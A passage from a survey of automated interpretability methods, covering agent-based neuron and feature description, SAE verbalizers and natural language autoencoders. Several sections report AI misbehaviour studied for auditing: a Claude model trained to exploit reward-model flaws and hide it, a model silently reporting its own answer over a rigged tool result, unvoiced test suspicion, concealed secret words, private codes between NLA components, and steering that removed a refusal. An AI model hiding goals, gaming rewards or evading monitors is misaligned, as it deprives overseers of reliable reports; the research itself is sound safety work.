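Schwettmann and colleagues also compared experiments with ready-made examples. For each function, they prepared ten inputs, two related to the answer and eight unrelated. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 described the function from these examples, its own experiments, or both. A judge then used the description to pick the right example out of three, so guessing would score about 0.33.

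| Evidence | GPT-4, concepts | GPT-4, facts | GPT-3.5, concepts | GPT-3.5, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Experiments only | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

GPT-4 did much worse on concepts when it had to find the relevant inputs itself. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*. Once it had the examples, further experiments didn't improve its score on concepts, though they helped considerably with facts. So exemplars are a good starting point for an agent, but they aren't enough on their own.

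The best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It often missed local exceptions, such as when a function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The scoring penalises these omissions only lightly. Only two of the ten test questions for such a function concern the exception, so a description that omits it could still get eight right.

The models are from 2023, and current ones would probably score higher. But any agent that chooses its own inputs can still miss a trigger by never testing it.

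### Experiments on inputs and on the unit

All of these experiments change the input and measure the unit's activation. They give better evidence than exemplars about what causes a unit to fire, because the agent can change one thing and keep the rest the same. But they don't show how the unit's firing affects the rest of the model. Atkinson and Feucht, following Huang and colleagues, make this criticism of MAIA and argue that a description also needs to be tested by intervening on the unit itself.

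To learn what a unit's firing causes, you have to change the unit and measure the model's output, as with the "price war" sentence. For example, if the "stop" feature seems to make "until" more likely in "We won't stop until we win", an agent could give the model "We won't stop", ablate the feature, and check whether "until" becomes less likely.

| | Experiment on inputs | Experiment on the unit |
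|---|---|---|
| What the agent changes | the text or picture | the unit's activation |
| What it measures | the unit's activation | the model's output |
| Example | replace "don't stop" with "please stop" | ablate the feature after "won't stop" |
| What it can establish | what causes the unit to fire | what the unit's firing causes |

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that writes one description of a feature's inputs, another of its effect on the output, and a third of how the two are connected. In their example, a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely", so either "cats" or "affectionate words" alone would describe only half of what it does.

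To test the inputs, DAFI writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, which is low if either rate is low:

input score = 2 × (share of expected prompts that fire) × (share of near misses that stay silent) / (sum of the two shares)

For example, the feature might fire on every prompt written for "'stop' after 'don't'". But if it also fires on four of the ten near misses because they contain "won't stop", it will stay silent on only six, and the score will be 2 × 1 × 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.75.

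To score a description against the model's output, DAFI changes the feature's activation, usually at the token where the feature fires most strongly, and records which next tokens become more or less likely. The description gains points for covering tokens that become more likely and loses points for covering those that become less likely.

On 100 Gemma features, DAFI's input score was 91.4 per cent, against 78.3 for SAGE, an agent that describes only inputs. Its output score was 66.7 per cent, against 27.8 for TokenChange. DAFI had an unfair advantage in the second comparison because it can revise its description for up to ten rounds using feedback from the same kind of score, while TokenChange makes one attempt. DAFI also used about 157 times as many tokens as TokenChange, although that total covers all three descriptions.

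Among the features whose inputs and outputs DAFI could describe reliably, 70.7 per cent had different input and output meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found a similar pattern by hand, with 59 per cent of their pairs of descriptions not simply alike. The share depends on how different two meanings must be to count as different, but an agent that experiments only on inputs will often miss part of what a feature does.

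Parkhamchuk and Payne gave their agent a steering tool to catch features that are best described by their output, which they estimated to be about 15 per cent of those they examined. The agent rarely used the tool, because steering didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it reworded its description 45 times to gain 2 per cent, without running any more tests.

That agent averaged 81.6 per cent across three scores, while the one-pass software Delphi averaged 83.8 per cent. In several runs the agent found a correct description and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi, so high scores evidently depend more on searching for the right wording than on careful investigation.

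### InterpAgent

InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, keeps several competing descriptions of a feature. For each one, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that shouldn't, then runs them through the model. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, looks at where the best ones fail and writes new versions. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

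The system also records every description, test prompt, activation and intervention, a history that one-pass explainers don't provide. Someone who doubts a label can check which near misses the agent tried and test any it left out.

For one feature, testing exposed a gap in the one-pass label, which described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting. Prompts written to fit that label activated the feature no more than the controls did. The revised description added that the text was informal French, and prompts written to fit it activated the feature 2.5 standard deviations more strongly. Detection scores barely revealed the problem, since the old label scored 0.89 and the new one scored 1.

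The tests are noisy, however. Another draft used almost the same words to describe the feature, as informal French phrases in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, but its prompts activated the feature less than the controls did. With so few prompts, the choice of sentences can affect the result more than the description does.

The main results are also weaker than they look, because the researchers ranked each one-pass label against four revised versions and counted a win for revision if any of the four came first. If all five were equally good, revision would win 80 per cent of the time by chance. The last column divides the wins for revision by four.

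| Explainer | Features | One-pass label came first | A revised version came first | Average for each revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 19.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% | 20.8% |

With Gemini and Claude, revision did about as well as chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more than twice as often as the average revised version. These figures don't support the paper's claim of consistent improvement. A fairer test would compare the original label with the agent's final choice on new prompts.

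One of the seven measures, InterpAgent's version of fuzzing, may also reward the wrong answer. A judge sees a passage with one or two random tokens marked and decides whether they are responsible for the activation. The score rises when the judge says yes, but a judge given a precise description should usually say no, because the tokens were picked at random.

Interventions are optional in InterpAgent and don't affect the ranking by default. In one, the researchers strengthened a feature that the agent had linked to Spanish language and culture. The model's continuation of "Hello, my name is" changed from Michael at the University of Iowa to Carlos at the University of Costa Rica. In another, they pushed a feature for hazardous content in the negative direction, and the model stopped refusing one request. It still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless questions normally,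 so general damage to the model is a less likely explanation, though the published example covers only a few prompts.

Revising a description with GPT-4o mini cost about $0.006 per feature, roughly 34 times as much as writing a single label. That is cheap enough for thousands of features, but to justify the price, the agent would need to produce better descriptions than a pipeline that writes dozens of one-pass drafts and keeps the best.

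### Goodfire's study of Qwen neurons

The most favourable results come from Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, who published their study of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in November 2026 as a companion to Cammarata's essay. They asked whether neurons have identifiable functions, whether each neuron has only a few, and whether a short description can predict when a neuron fires.

Their first result was that ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This shows that the model can predict fairly well using only its strongest activations, so a description that covers those may cover most of what matters. It doesn't show that every strong activation matters, and a small average rise could hide a larger loss on some uncommon task.

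Next, they traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" according to these connections. Two kinds of text that look unrelated can therefore belong to the same mode, if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that affected the model far more than the others. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for "tornado".

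Agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways.

In the first test, a judge used the description to distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time. This shows that the description gets the general subject right, but not that it is specific enough, because random text is seldom close to the subject. For a neuron that fires only on Colorado, "American states" might do almost as well as "Colorado", since few random passages mention any state. Testing on passages about Utah or Wyoming would show that "Colorado" is the better description.

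As with the crowd workers' ratings, a modest error rate can produce many false alarms when a neuron fires rarely. If the neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge mislabels 5 per cent of those passages and 5 per cent of the rest, the neuron will have fired in only 16 per cent of the passages the judge picks.

In the second, harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions, much as in OpenAI's ablation score. In passages where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. For example, if ablation added 100 units of error and at most 80 were repairable, the predictions would have removed about 58.

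A description that named only the general subject would probably do badly on this test, because the result depends on the timing and strength of the predictions. But the test covers only strong activations and, like the ablation score, still tests a description of the neuron's inputs. A description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron could score perfectly without mentioning the name.

In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions contain real triggers, since text based on an accidental feature of the exemplars would be unlikely to exceed that maximum. It can't show that a description is complete. A writer who knew only that a neuron responds to Colorado could exceed the maximum without discovering that it also responds to "tornado".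 The text may also be unlike anything the model normally reads, for instance if it repeats the trigger many times.

The three tests measure how good the descriptions are. To measure what the experiments contributed, researchers would have to compare these descriptions with one-pass descriptions of the same neurons.

### Agents compared with published answers

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for circuits rather than neurons. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. They mostly looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In the best-known task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

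Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, could see which tokens a head attended to and project the model's internal states onto its vocabulary. It could also experiment on a component directly by replacing its output with its output on another prompt. In each round the agent proposed three to five explanations and chose experiments to test them, making about 14 tool calls per component. The one-pass baseline used the same model but received a fixed set of results from the same tools.

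GPT-5 judged how well each explanation matched the descriptions that human experts had published for six tasks. Both systems came fairly close to the experts, and the agent did no better overall than the baseline. However, the researchers had helped the baseline by choosing informative prompts and running the tools for it. An agent might have more of an advantage on unfamiliar tasks, where nobody knows which experiments to run.

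The published answers also distort the scores, because a system would lose points for doubting a label even when the doubt was justified. For example, experts had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases.

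A more awkward problem is that an agent may remember a published explanation instead of finding it by experiment. Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John circuit and their jobs without running any experiments, and GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit. This would not have been obvious from Claude's answers during the analysis, because it didn't mention knowing the circuit, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still got some heads wrong. On another task, Claude guessed an explanation close to the published one.

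Haklay and colleagues mixed random noise into the experimental results to test how much Claude relied on memory. Scores hardly changed until noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, and then fell sharply. The fall shows that Claude was using the results. Scores may have held steady before that because Claude was filling gaps from memory, or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

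Comparing only final answers also ignores how a system reached them. For example, the agent tested its explanation of a head by trying prompts about companies instead of people. It got no credit for this test if the baseline reached the same answer without it.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no published answers. They swap the weights of two attention heads and measure how much the model's output changes. If the heads do the same job, the output should barely change. A system scores well if the heads it groups together are more interchangeable than heads from different groups. On five tasks, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

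The agent's average was higher than the baseline's on two of the five tasks and lower on three, so flawed published answers don't fully explain its failure to outperform the baseline. But the swap test checks only whether the heads in a group do the same job, so a system could group them perfectly and still describe that job wrongly.

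## Models trained to put activations into words

The explainers described so far work from evidence about a unit, such as exemplars, lists of promoted tokens or experimental results. Researchers have also trained language models to receive a vector from inside a network and describe what it means. Some of these models read one SAE feature at a time, while others read a layer's whole state at one token.

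### Reading one feature

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a Gemma 3 model a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". They added a feature's vector (the direction d in the SAE formula) to the model's activations on the prompt's last four tokens, and the model completed the sentence without being given any exemplars.

Meng and colleagues trained the model on up to 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia, which earlier explainers had written from exemplars. Training made each word of the existing description more probable. But many of these descriptions weren't good enough to learn from. When the researchers inspected 200 random features from one SAE by hand, they found no clear pattern in the top passages for 155 of them. Of the other 45, 22 had a wrong description. Only 23 (11.5 per cent) had both a clear pattern and an accurate description, so they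 used another language model to filter the training and test data.

The best version, with 27 billion parameters, gave descriptions that agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 per cent of 1,000 unseen features that met the training standard and 56 per cent of 1,000 that met a stricter one. Agreement was 80.5 per cent on 200 low-numbered features, which this SAE's training prioritises. Before training, the same model reached at most 2.5 per cent on each set.

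These scores can't show whether SAEVerbalizer beats the exemplar method, because they measure agreement with the exemplar-based descriptions. The judge was also lenient and accepted descriptions broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's. In a few selected cases, SAEVerbalizer's wording looks better. For example, one feature always fires most strongly on the word "forever". SAEVerbalizer described it as "forever", while Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

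SAEVerbalizer is also limited by its input. It is given the vector that a feature adds to the model's activations, but not the separate weights that determine when the feature fires. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' feature, for example, fires on business competition and promotes "war", so SAEVerbalizer would have to learn to write "business competition" from a vector that points towards "war".

*SAEExplainer* also starts by imitating Neuronpedia's descriptions, but then trains the explainer on the features' real activations:

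1. The explainer writes six candidate descriptions of a feature.
2. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each candidate.
3. Each candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its four texts.
4. Training makes the best candidate more probable and a plausible but lower-scoring one less probable.

The researchers ran this procedure twice, then tested the explainer on 300 unseen features in each of two layers of three models. The table gives the percentages for layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written texts that raise the feature's activation above half its known maximum. The input and output tests come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

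| Descriptions | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars, GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 33.9 | 49.0 | 69.3 |
| Exemplars, GPT-5 | 54.5 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Exemplars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7 | 61.3 | 71.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 58.4 | 68.0 | 76.0 |

SAEExplainer had the best generative accuracy in all six layers, and the best input and output scores in five of the six. Three people also used the descriptions to choose which of two similar texts activated a feature. They averaged 43.7 correct answers out of 50 with SAEExplainer's descriptions, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with Neuronpedia's default ones. Guessing would average 25.

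Most of the gain over Neuronpedia's default disappears when a stronger model reads the exemplars. The lead in generative accuracy also partly reflects the training, which rewarded descriptions for doing well on a very similar measure. Like SASC's score, that reward doesn't penalize descriptions for being too narrow. SAEExplainer described one Llama feature as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text full of such titles activated the feature about four times as strongly as its recorded maximum. This doesn't show whether the feature needs a film title or just the word. When the researchers let the explainer choose from more candidates, generative accuracy rose but the output score fell.

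### Describing a whole activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a layer's entire activation vector at one token, where hundreds of features may be active. A feature's description, by contrast, is supposed to hold for every input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

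An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the vector h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces

average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that lead to better reconstructions more probable. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

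FVE = 1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the rebuilt vectors have an error of 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on these guesses, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Then they switched to training on reconstruction, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier style.

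The researchers tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they could predict what the vector should contain. Scores rose during training, although some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. As the researchers acknowledge, a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these tests don't show that an NLA reveals anything the text doesn't.

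An auditing test gives better evidence that NLAs are useful. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in a reward model, which grades answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify this as the root cause of Haiku's odd habits without seeing its training data. SAE features didn't reliably help. An NLA for a later layer revealed some of the habits but not their common cause.

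Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, after noticing that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had already worked out 491 before calling the tool, and then used that stored answer.

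Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the question, and the model drew on this earlier answer more than on the tool's result. This supports the NLA's explanation of where 491 came from.

The NLA's texts also mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at earlier tokens. The researchers therefore took the mentions to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The attribution graph doesn't test that interpretation.

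### Picking out a state and explaining it

How much does a good reconstruction score tell you about claims like these? Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argued in October that it tells you very little:

1. The score measures only how close the rebuilt vector is to the original.
2. To get a close match, a text only has to pick out the right vector.
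3. A text can do that without saying what the vector does in the model, or while saying something false about it.
4. A text is a faithful explanation only if the role it gives the vector is the vector's real role.
5. So a good score doesn't show that a text is a faithful explanation.

Šekrst and Geld's main example comes from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represents Texas before it answers "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld compare two descriptions of the model's internal representation of Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". If the reconstructor recovers only Texas from each, both get the same score. But only "the state where Dallas is" shows how the model got from the question to Texas.

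Both descriptions are true, so this example shows only that the score can miss which one is more informative. The score could also miss a false claim. Suppose an NLA's text mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the vector, replacing the part about bad news with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording moved the rebuilt vector.

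The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is partly a question of fact. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a related question on a public NLA for the language model Qwen 2.5 7B by changing 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of them, though the test is insensitive, so the true share may be higher. Paraphrasing the text did little damage to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mainly on the text's general subject.

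Šekrst and Geld concede that their two descriptions wouldn't give identical reconstructions, because the real vector holds much more than Texas. They also concede that a claim about a vector's role may change the reconstruction, though the score then reflects where the claim moves the vector, not whether it is true. They accept that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treat the score as proof. Anthropic's researchers back up each case study with another method, and advise readers to look for recurring themes and test them as hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld's complaint is partly about publicity, such as the section on what Claude "thinks but doesn't say" in Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*.

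The best reply is that editing an NLA's text can predictably change what the model does. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed references to rabbits in the NLA's text to mice, rebuilt a vector from each of the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's activations. Steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

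That might only show that adding a vector for "mouse" makes the model write "mouse". A second experiment provides stronger evidence. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd answers more often than with a random vector. The edit didn't name the new answer, so the text had captured something the model used in choosing. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public service.

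Šekrst and Geld respond that these experiments show that the edited word picks out a state that affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. More importantly, the evidence comes from steering, not from the reconstruction score. The experiments therefore show that some NLA text describes causes correctly, which supports the method, but they don't show that the score is a valid test.

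Anthropic's researchers also found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the reconstruction score is somewhat related to truth. But the effect was noisy, and the claims were all about the input text. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting false claims related to the subject also did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, as you would expect if claims close to the right subject raise the score even when they are false.

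*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a more general version of the objection. If a verbalizer swapped "Ohio" and "Texas" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the vector, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but anyone reading the text would get the wrong state.

Denamganaï also tested two real NLAs, for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, by having a language model read an NLA's text and pick a true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. On a scale where 0 is the score with shuffled texts and 100 is perfect, the language model scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma, compared with 92 to 100 when it read the conversation itself. The texts were much better for identifying which conversation a vector came from, but their details about it were unreliable.

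Denamganaï also tested whether the NLA's texts reveal when a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which is the kind of information a reader would most want from an explanation. Reading the conversation doesn't settle this, so Denamganaï checked by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations, but the NLA's texts never mentioned the hint. Both models are much smaller than the Claude models Anthropic studied, though, so larger NLAs may do better.

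Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a text that identifies a vector from its claims about the vector's role, and treating those claims as hypotheses until they pass an intervention test. If changing a claim doesn't change the reconstructed vector, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If the reconstructed vector does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two vectors and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

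They also argue that no independent check exists in the cases that matter most, such as when a model hides a goal or privately suspects a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never said so. More realistic prompts tended to lower the NLA's measure, but the same would happen if the state only tracked artificial formatting. The claim that no check exists is too strong, though, because even if nobody can observe the suspicion directly, researchers can change the state and see whether the model behaves as if it were no longer being tested, much as Šekrst and Geld recommend.

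### Failures compared with exemplar-based descriptions

NLAs often invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Explainers that use exemplars also write false descriptions, but a description of a unit makes one general claim that you can test on thousands of new inputs. An NLA's text makes many claims about a single activation. You can check its claims about the input against the original passage, but not its claims about the model's thinking.

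More training doesn't seem to solve the problem of false claims. Anthropic's researchers found that their rate stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the procedure on three open models and found that invention increased as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with extensions to the method, such as letting an NLA use several layers and positions. They also found that long training could lower scores on some auditing tasks after an early improvement.

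The describer's prior knowledge affects both kinds of description. An explainer reading exemplars may mistake a familiar pattern for the real trigger, and SAEVerbalizer can learn such mistakes from its training labels. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* traces an NLA's habits partly to Claude's initial guesses about roughly 500,000 snippets. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an NLA that began with implausible guesses reached nearly the same reconstruction score as a standard one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

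Prior knowledge also complicates the auditing test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the NLA from the target model, which had been trained on invented research about reward-model flaws. The verbalizer's descriptions could therefore have come from its own weights. Such descriptions would still help an auditor, but they wouldn't prove that the information was in the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that NLAs can extract new information from a vector. In most cases, an NLA recovered a secret word that a model had been trained to conceal, using the difference between that model's activations and those of the original model.

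An NLA can also learn wording that helps the reconstructor but misleads people. In some of Anthropic's early runs without the initial training on Claude's guesses, the text became garbled while the FVE increased. Dingeto found a less obvious form of this problem in small artificial models where the true content of every vector was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstruction depended on. A separately trained reconstructor relied far less on the false statements but still relied on the true ones.

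When Anthropic's researchers paraphrased the texts from their finished NLAs or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so they found little sign of private codes. Denamganaï found private conventions in Gemma's NLA but not in Qwen's. Private codes therefore can't fully explain why both NLAs did badly at separating true accounts from false ones.

Exemplar-based descriptions face a milder form of this risk when researchers select them with a trained simulator, as Choi and colleagues did. A useful check in both cases is to score the same text with a model that wasn't used in the training.
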